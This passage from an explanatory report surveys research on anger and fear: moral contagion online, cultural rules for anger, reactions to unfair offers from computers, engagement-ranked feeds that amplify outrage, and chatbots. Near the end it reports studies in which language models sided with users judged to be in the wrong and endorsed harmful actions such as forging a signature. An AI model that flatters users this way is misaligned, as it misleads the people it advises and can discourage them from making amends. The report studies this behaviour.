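Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted even the general pattern. They repeated the analysis on six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19 and the #MeToo movement, and found the effect in two. When they controlled for other influences, such as how many followers the writer had, it remained in only one. They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and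 Z. In five of the six collections, counting those letters predicted sharing better than counting moral-emotional words. Since nobody thinks the letters cause sharing, they used this result to warn against relying on correlations in very large collections of data.

The original team replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the study on 849,266 messages, with an analysis plan registered in advance, and found a 15% increase per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, they found a 12% increase. The average effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than the first estimate.

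More correlations still can't show that the words cause the sharing, but experiments can. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,498 people. Adding moral-emotional wording to political messages made participants say they were more willing to share them, although people may not share everything they say they would.

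The news website Upworthy routinely showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests and found that, in a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased clicks by 2.3%. This effect is small because headlines were clicked only about 1.4% of the times they appeared, and a 2.3% increase would raise that to just over 1.42%.

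The researchers had expected words of anger and fear to attract clicks as well. Fear words slightly reduced clicks, and anger words made no clear difference. This may be because clicking is private and sharing is public, so people may share an angry post partly to show which side they are on. Brady and Van Bavel's results fit this explanation, because people who shared such messages came across as more committed to their own side and less open-minded. If the explanation is right, a feed that learns from shares could show angrier posts than one that learns from clicks.

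Outside American politics, too, the effect of moral-emotional wording depends on the topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that such wording helped posts spread in some debates. In another, posts spread through fear, and moral-emotional wording could discourage sharing.

### Who may be angry, and at whom?

Anthropologists have studied such differences by living with people whose rules about anger are unlike their own. Catherine Lutz's *Unnatural Emotions* (1988) describes her fieldwork in the late 1970s on Ifaluk, a small atoll in Micronesia. The islanders use the word *song* for justified anger at someone who has broken a rule, for instance by failing to share food. A person who feels *song* may refuse to eat or speak with the offender. The offender ought to respond to this anger with *metagu*, a kind of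 fear or anxiety, and put things right. People on Ifaluk think well of someone who feels *metagu* because it keeps that person out of trouble.

Jean Briggs found very different rules in the Canadian Arctic, where she spent about seventeen months in the 1960s as the adopted daughter of an Inuit family. In *Never in Anger* (1970), she writes that the adults rarely showed anger and considered outbursts childish. When visiting fishermen damaged one of the community's canoes and wanted to borrow another, Briggs spoke to them angrily. She was defending her hosts' interests, but her hosts kept their distance from her for about three months.

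The Inuit family that hosted Briggs noticed her anger at once and took it very seriously. People on Ifaluk also responded strongly to anger, but they had different ideas about when to show it and what should happen next. Evidence from two small communities can't prove that all people respond to anger, though it shows how much the triggers and the rules of display can differ among people who do.

The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild called such expectations "feeling rules". They cover what people should feel as well as what they should show, as when a wedding guest tries to feel happy. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), she described how an airline trained flight attendants to suppress their anger at rude passengers, for example by imagining that a passenger was afraid of flying. Debt collectors, by contrast, sometimes had to sound angrier than they felt.

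A company can now give either job to a chatbot, which can stay polite to a rude passenger without any of the effort that Hochschild described. But people haven't settled on feeling rules for the passenger who talks to a chatbot. A passenger who swears at a flight attendant knows that most people would disapprove, but may not know whether they would disapprove of swearing at a chatbot.

### Are people less angry at an unfair computer?

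Researchers often study anger at unfairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people refuse offers of around 20% of the sum about half the time, and many say they refused out of anger.

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003) reports an experiment in which 19 people played the game as responders in a brain scanner. They believed that ten of their offers came from people they had just met and ten from a computer, but the researchers had set all the offers in advance and used the same ones for both. Participants refused offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

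Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a part of the brain that responds when people feel anger or disgust. It responds to pain and hunger too, so the scans alone do not show that the participants were angry.

Asking people about their anger gives more direct evidence. In *I'm Worth More than That*, 44 participants refused 55% of unfair offers and 2% of fair ones. Unfair offers made them angrier when they came from a person than from a computer. Participants also refused offers from people more often, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, participants also refused human offers more often. Whether the difference was larger for unfair offers than for fair ones depended on the statistical method.

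People may also have a practical reason to accept a bad offer from a computer, since refusing takes money away from a human proposer but not from a computer. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with a version in which proposers keep their share even if the responder refuses. People refused far less often in that version, and the researchers concluded that a preference for fair outcomes explains refusals better than anger does.

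On this view, a responder could be furious with a computer and still accept its dollar. The two explanations are partly compatible, because an angry person may want the offender to lose money and see no point in refusing if it can't. But refusals are a poor measure of anger at a computer, which has no money to lose.

A better comparison would use a machine that acts for a person who keeps the money. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an early version of ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of participants, who kept the money. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept out of 10, and on average they asked for about as much from ChatGPT (4.17) as from a person (4.12). But people offered less when ChatGPT was answering for the other participant (4.53) than when that participant answered in person (4.81).

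This agrees with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people treat a machine better when someone else receives its winnings. However, deciding on a minimum in advance is calmer than looking at an offer of one dollar, and may make people less angry. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged it just as appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model acting for someone as to refuse one from a person.

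People can also resent those who use machines. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in the UK learned that others had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in pictures, some of them with a language model's help. Participants had 40 pence of their own, and each penny they spent destroyed five pence of someone's bonus. They gained nothing by doing this, but on average they destroyed 36% of the bonus when someone had used the model for every task.

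The more a person had used the model, the more of their money participants destroyed. That increase is better evidence of resentment than the 36%, because some people in such games destroy others' money for no apparent reason. People who said they had not used the model lost more than people the researchers had observed not using it, presumably because participants suspected them of lying. The study measured spending rather than feelings, so participants' motive for hurting others could also have been envy or a sense of fairness. Whatever the motive, people's use of the model changed how others treated them, even though the model took no part in the game.

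### Does a machine gain anything by acting angry?

Anger can win concessions in negotiations between people. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, participants bargained through a computer with a program they believed was a person, and received information about this opponent's mood. They conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one because they took anger as a sign that the opponent was close to their limit.

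de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, told people that they were negotiating with a computer, and the angry agent still won more than the happy one. Another experiment with animated characters points the other way. People conceded more to an angry character than to a neutral one, but the effect was significant only when they thought that a person was controlling it.

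The idea that people read anger as information may help explain the conflict. A seller's angry face is useful to a buyer if it shows that the seller will not go much lower. A machine's programmed frown is useful only if the designer tied it to the machine's lowest price, and buyers may differ in whether they assume this. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling some participants that the machine frowns at random and others that it frowns as it nears its lowest price.

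Anger can also backfire. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, found that people for whom the disputed object had moral significance conceded less when they saw an angry face and more when they saw a sad one. Someone selling their late father's watch, for example, may take an angry bid as an insult rather than as information about the buyer's budget.

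*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) had language models haggle with each other and gave some of the buyers an emotion to act out. Angry buyers drew steep price cuts but rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers won smaller concessions and closed 29% of their negotiations, the highest rate of any emotion, while another 41% ran out of turns. These results describe how models respond to each other, and a human seller might give up on an angry buyer more quickly or more slowly than a model would.

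Designers might find a machine that notices anger more useful than one that displays it. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) found, as earlier research had, that anger escalated disputes between people in text chats. It proposes AI agents that could detect an escalating dispute and intervene before it gets worse. It also found that expressions of compassion mattered, so an agent that looked only for anger could fail to notice that two people were already settling their dispute.

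### Angry customers and bullied robots

Companies often give chatbots a name, a face and a friendly manner, but this can make matters worse for angry customers. In *Blame the Bot*, Cammy Crolic and colleagues (2022) analysed conversations with a telecommunications company's chatbot and then ran experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied if the chatbot seemed human, and thought less of the company. Other customers did not react this way.

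Crolic and colleagues attribute this to expectations. People expect a chatbot that seems human to be able to solve their problem, so they are more annoyed when it fails. If that is right, a plain chatbot that admits what it can't do may suit a complaints line better than one that seems human. The finding also complicates the idea that people simply carry their social habits over to machines, since people were harsher when the chatbot had a human manner.

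People also mistreat robots that have done nothing to annoy them. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, small groups are more likely than individuals to bully a robot. When Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) put a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, children blocked its way, hit it and insulted it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* describes how the team programmed the robot to predict when abuse was likely and move closer to adults.

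Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2016) asked 23 of the children about the abuse for *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*. Most had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it, and about half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing. So the abuse had little to do with anger, and believing that the robot noticed did not stop them and may even have added to their enjoyment. The owners who held funerals for their robot dogs also responded to signs of life in a machine, but they had lived with those dogs for years.

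These children were between five and nine years old, and the interviews took place after the event, when some may have wanted to excuse themselves. We can't infer from their answers why adults kick delivery robots. Adults may be angry for reasons young children don't have, such as worry about losing work to a machine.

### Fear of AI

Singler, who collected the "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, has also proposed an "anthropology of anxiety", meaning close attention to what people fear, what form the fear takes, and which stories and beliefs have shaped it. One of her examples is the Twitter reaction to a 2018 video of Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid robot, jumping over obstacles. People wrote that they were scared, mentioned the *Terminator* films and posted memes. Many were joking, so the tweets are better evidence of the stories people associate with robots than of how frightened they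 were.

Singler explains the unease by adapting an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil, for example, counts as dirt on a dinner plate but not in a garden. Singler calls AI "mind out of place", which makes people anxious because they sense a mind where they did not expect one. This explains unease about a leaping robot well, but it is less useful for explaining why a translator worries about losing clients to a program, since the translator need not think the program has a mind.

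The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Both countries use a great deal of AI, so exposure alone can't explain the difference. "Concerned" is also a mild word, and people who choose it may be thinking of job losses, false information or human extinction.

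Much of this fear is arguably mistaken. A robot jumping over a box is not evidence that robots will hunt people, but films have taught audiences to connect the two. Singler also points out that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble older religious ones. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. Some readers were so distressed that the forum's founder banned the topic. Members compared the idea to the fear of God they had learned at Sunday school.

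Knowing where a fear comes from does not settle whether the danger is real. A child who learns from a fairy tale that wolves are dangerous has learned something true. Some people who know AI well also worry about it. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers could be wrong, and the effect of wording suggests that many had no firm estimate, but we can't attribute their answers to ignorance of the technology.

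Other fears are easier to check. Parents have good reason to fear that child-protection software will wrongly flag their family, since most of the warnings in the four-council test were wrong. Fear can also be reasonable when the feared event is unlikely, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even if it mostly goes off over burnt toast. But false alarms can still do harm, for instance if a patient turns down an AI reading of a scan that would have found a tumour. To judge whether people are too frightened or not frightened enough, researchers would need to ask them exactly what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is, rather than whether they are more concerned than excited.

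## What happens when ranking algorithms learn from anger and fear?

Social media apps have far more posts than anyone could read, so most large platforms use feed ranking, in which an algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. The algorithm usually favours posts that it predicts will get engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that a platform can record. If angry posts get more engagement, the algorithm will show more of them, even if none of its designers intended this.

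X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. Li and Gao (2026) explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* how the 2023 version worked. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 posts, around half of them from accounts the user followed. It estimated how likely the user was to react to each post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

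An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a sunset and a 1% chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or about 0.24. An insulting post about a politician has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores about 0.69. The insult ranks much higher, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. A reply telling the writer to shut up counts as much as one saying thank you. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the weight for replies to 5. If the weight for likes had stayed the same, the insult would still rank higher, by 0.26 to 0.15.

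Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which users' behaviour becomes data, the algorithm learns from that data to make later predictions, and those predictions change what users see and therefore how they behave.

### What people learn from a feed

People learn what others think and value partly by watching them, and they watch some people more closely than others. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks* that people are biased towards learning from "PRIME" information, meaning information that is prestigious, comes from their own group (the "ingroup"), or is moral or emotional. These biases can be useful. Someone who moves to a farming village would benefit from copying its most successful farmer and noticing what makes the neighbours angry.

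But the newcomer will get the wrong idea if somebody arranges for them to hear every quarrel in the village and few of the ordinary conversations. Brady and colleagues think ranking algorithms do something similar. PRIME posts hold people's attention, so the algorithms show too many of them, and users come to believe that other people are more hostile than they really are. The researchers call this functional misalignment, a mismatch between what engineers optimise an algorithm for and the human purpose it should serve, which here is learning about other people.

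*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested part of this account on 7,295 people in a simulated social network. Its four studies found that ranking by engagement overrepresented ingroup, moral and emotional posts about politics, which distorted participants' sense of what was normal.

Lerman uses the term more broadly, for any gap between the behaviour an algorithm predicts and what people want, need or value. In Lerman's explanation, algorithms learn mainly from quick reactions because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. Feedback then magnifies small differences across millions of users. Lerman's evidence includes MusicLab, an experiment that ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but different songs became popular in identical settings, and quality predicted their success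 poorly. This shows that feedback can separate popularity from quality, even without anger or personalised feeds.

Lerman applies the same account to polarization and to teenagers' mental health, where the emotion is envy rather than anger. The article presents no new data, and its account covers so many harms that it is hard to test as a whole. Some parts are easier to test, such as the claim that people react to posts they would rather not see.

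Users also learn what to post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues studied moral outrage, or anger at someone seen as having broken a moral rule, among 7,331 Twitter users. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later, and two experiments with 240 people supported the conclusion that this feedback caused the increase. People also adjusted their outrage to what was normal in their network. If an algorithm shows outraged posts to more people, their writers may get more likes and shares and so post more outrage, which the algorithm could then promote.

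### How quickly could anger take over?

Suppose, for illustration, that angry posts make up 10% of a feed and calm posts make up the rest. People react to 5% of the angry posts they see and 4% of the calm ones. In each round, the algorithm multiplies each type's share by its reaction rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. In the first round, angry posts get 10 × 5 = 50 and calm posts get 90 × 4 = 360, so the angry share becomes 50 out of 410, or about 12%. After ten rounds, it is about 51%.

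That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table compares it with two other cases. In one, angry posts get 2.3% more reactions than calm ones, which is how much each additional negative word increased clicks on Upworthy's headlines. In the other, angry posts keep their original 25% advantage, but the algorithm starts each round from what people have posted, 10% of which is angry, rather than from the previous feed.

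| Rounds | 25% advantage, building on the last feed | 2.3% advantage, building on the last feed | 25% advantage, starting from 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 25% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 51% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 91% | 15% | 12% |

A preference for angry posts fills a feed with them only if the advantage compounds and there are enough angry posts to show, so it matters whether people learn to write more of them when they are rewarded for it. The illustration also assumes that people never tire of anger. If their reaction rate to angry posts fell to 4% once those posts made up a quarter of the feed, the growth would stop there. A platform could also cancel the advantage by multiplying the score of every angry post by 0.8. The illustration doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be an hour or a year.

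### Do these feeds really contain more anger?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of 806 users' Twitter feeds from February 2023. One version contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The other, a "chronological" feed, contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, which made it possible to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of whom to follow. Users then rated the tweets in a random order.

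The table shows how much more emotion there was with the algorithm's tweets. The units are standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings normally vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Emotion | Expressed by the writer | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in the writer's anger was 0.75. The tweets the algorithm selected were also more hostile towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. They also made readers slightly happier, by 0.12.

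For each tweet, Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. This is good evidence of functional misalignment in political content. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so it would be wrong to say that engagement-based feeds generally give people what they don't want.

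The algorithm may promote some of this content because people reply to argue with it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, such as caring or tradition. The accounts people followed tended to express their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to express different ones. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to slightly opposed their values. If people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm gives replies a high weight, it will show them more posts they object to.

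Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test this explanation with an experiment. The evidence about replies is also limited. Of the 961 reactions they recorded from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

More recent work has found a similar tilt towards hostile content. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. An AI agent controlled each account, choosing which posts to like and whom to follow based on a description of an invented person. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic and polarising posts than the chronological one. The agents may not react as people do, but they let the researchers change the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the "user's" personality the same.

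None of these researchers controlled X's algorithm, so they could not vary how it ranked posts. Brady and colleagues instead built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller platform that allows this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third was a remedy they designed. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by up to nearly 80% after it.

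This is strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases outrage in a feed, but weaker evidence for the rest of the loop, because the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Brady's explanation is that small groups of very active users write and react to most of the extreme content, and the algorithm treats their reactions as a sign of what everybody wants. If so, the illustration above is misleading about who drives the loop, because most people could ignore angry posts and still get more of them.

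### Does an angrier feed change people's attitudes?

Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing political side rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The best-known results come from several large experiments that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. One replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Others removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but none of these changes to the feed had a detectable effect on polarization.

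Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*: the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who had already used it for years. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also see what happened when people switched the algorithm on.

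Switching the algorithm on made people's political opinions somewhat more conservative, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control they like to have.

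This explains how an algorithm could have lasting effects that switching it off in an experiment would not reveal. But it doesn't explain the findings on affective polarization (dislike of the other side), because switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on that either.

An experiment that targeted particular posts, rather than the whole feed, did find an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a server, where a language model scored political posts on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising. After three days without changes,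 the extension moved polarising posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All three scales ran from 0 to 100, and each figure is the difference from the control group. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, in which people described their emotions over the previous week. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

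This study also gives some reason to doubt that anger takes over a feed as it did in the illustration. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, and eight years later, before the study changed participants' feeds, polarising posts made up 10.6% of what they saw. People reacted more to political posts than to others, but no more to polarising political posts than to moderate ones. A polarising post is not necessarily an angry one, and the share might have been lower without the algorithm. Even so, if the algorithm had simply compounded an advantage for hostile posts over those eight years, participants should have seen far more of them.

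The results are easier to reconcile if we compare what each experiment changed. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one removes some hostile posts but also changes much else. On X, for instance, posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Some of these changes may cancel each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter, and they chose people whose feeds contained at least some politics. They asked about feelings towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, so we can't tell from their study how long the warmth lasted.

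Timing and platform may matter too, since Facebook in 2020 differed from X in 2024. The studies also measured different things. A tweet can briefly make someone feel worse about Republicans, as in Milli's study, without changing how they feel about Republicans in general. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed changed people's beliefs about others, making them think their own side disliked the other side more. Unexpectedly, it also made them overestimate how much other users disapproved of toxic posts. Brady suspects this is because toxic posts attract so many objections.

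None of the experiments could show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed. Politicians and journalists might then write differently, and their posts would reach people on chronological feeds as well. The effects on attitudes could be larger than the experiments suggest, but nobody has measured them.

### What about fear?

Lerman lists fear alongside anger, outrage and envy as a reaction that algorithms amplify, but there is much less evidence for fear. Milli and colleagues measured anxiety, which is close to fear, and found that Twitter's algorithm increased it about half as much as it increased anger. Piccardi and colleagues asked people whether they felt angry, sad, calm or excited while using the feed, but not whether they felt afraid. Polarising posts had no detectable effect on how calm people felt, which is weak evidence against a large effect on fear. The Bluesky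 researchers measured outrage and emotional content in general.

There is also less reason to expect the loop to work the same way for fear. Fear words slightly reduced clicks on Upworthy's headlines. Someone frightened by a post about a nearby wildfire might read every update without liking or answering any of them. An algorithm that relied on viewing time could learn much more from this than one that relied on replies. As Milli and colleagues report, X's 2023 algorithm also predicted whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, and TikTok's reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video. Researchers could test this by ranking the same posts by replies for one group and by viewing time for another, then asking both groups how afraid they were.

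Fear may also turn into anger before a platform records it. A parent who reads about a dangerous toy may be frightened for their child but post a furious message about the manufacturer. Studies that classify only the words people post would count this as anger.

### What would a calmer feed cost?

One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets that each user rated highest from the roughly twenty they had seen. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it removed posts by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, this problem largely disappeared. They could not measure the effect on engagement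 because nobody used the simulated feed.

Piccardi and colleagues tested one remedy, moving hostile posts down the feed, and found no significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer polarising posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a company would want to know whether it had lost more than a third of its reposts.

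On Bluesky, Brady and colleagues tested a feed meant to reduce the influence of the most extreme and active users. People with this feed saw less outrage and toxic content than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. According to Northwestern University, the algorithm also favoured constructive posts and made toxic ones less likely to appear, so the drop in toxicity was partly a direct result of the design. Kellogg Insight, by contrast, describes the remedy as only reducing the influence of the loudest accounts, without judging content.

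Brady told Kellogg Insight that the new feed did not bore people into leaving. The experiment is a poor test of that, because participants had to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week, according to the instructions in the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). The ratings are still useful evidence that people liked the feed, but they can't show whether people would have kept coming back without being required to.

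In the largest test of remedies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers.

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but the change is small. The gap was one of ten main outcomes, and most of the others, including empathy for the other side and support for political violence, did not change. The result is more believable because all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction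 and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size.

The effect on use was small as well. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of two of the alternatives, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

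The most promising alternative algorithm moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down. It reduced polarization without making people's experiences significantly worse. A version that only moved the constructive posts up did not significantly reduce polarization, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

Li and Gao propose changing the ranking formula to hold a post back until the algorithm predicts enough replies and quotations, which they regard as more thoughtful than likes. In their simulation of X, this reduced the exposure of unreliable sources without reducing engagement. But they designed the change to limit misinformation, and it might make anger worse. If Epstein and colleagues are right that people often reply to posts they object to, a rule that requires replies would favour posts that start arguments.

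Even a cheap remedy may not appeal to a company that earns money from advertising and wants people to stay as long as possible. Jason Burton and his colleagues suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that regulation may therefore be necessary. Brady is more hopeful that platforms will change on their own, because he thinks pursuing short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns.

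Someone would also have to decide which anger to reduce. On Ifaluk, justified anger gets people to share their food, and an angry post about unpaid wages may be the only way to make an employer pay. An algorithm that moved every outraged post down the feed would hide that complaint along with the insults. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, but their classifier scored posts for moral outrage whether or not it was justified.

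## What changes when the machine converses and remembers?

Suppose someone is furious with their sister for missing their father's birthday. A social media feed can show them other people's posts about selfish relatives, while a chatbot can discuss this sister and this birthday, adjust its tone to the user's mood and reply within seconds at three in the morning. If it saves details from earlier conversations, it can also bring up what the sister did at Christmas.

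A ranking algorithm also adapts to each user, but it can only choose among existing items. A conversational model writes something new for one person, who can reply to it. Usually nobody else sees the exchange, so if a user complains that their sister didn't call, nobody can point out that she was in hospital that week.

Perfas (2026), in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes.

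### Judging a model by the relationship

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what it ought to do, which often includes following its users' goals. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have usually assumed that those goals are settled before the conversation starts. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, object that people's goals and judgements change as they talk to a model. They propose "socioaffective alignment", which means judging a model within the relationship it helps to create. On this view, a model that gives good answers can still fall short if the person is worse off after using it for a year.

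Kirk and colleagues list three features of close relationships. Each side's behaviour affects the other (interdependence), neither could be swapped for someone else (irreplaceability), and past encounters influence later ones (continuity). A relationship with a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has little of any of these. Memory adds continuity, and a model that has adapted to one user for months is harder to replace. Kirk and colleagues think it largely irrelevant whether the machine feels that it is in a relationship, because perceiving one is enough to affect the user.

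The proposal is hard to apply when preferences change. A shy man might talk to a chatbot every evening for a year and no longer want to meet anyone. The chatbot serves him well by his current preferences but has harmed him by those he held a year ago. Kirk and colleagues appeal to basic psychological needs, which are more stable than anyone's current wishes. This gives researchers something to measure, but someone still has to decide how much solitude is too much.

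### Whose side does a chatbot take?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

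People also agree with those who ask them for advice, though less often than the models do. On general advice questions, 39% of human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. Cheng and colleagues put the models' rate 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points because they describe it as the difference from the human baseline. That would bring the models' rate to about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models tested were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so these rates may not apply to current models.

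The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much people who got sycophantic replies differed from the others on scales from 1 to 7. "Making amends" includes apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

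| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
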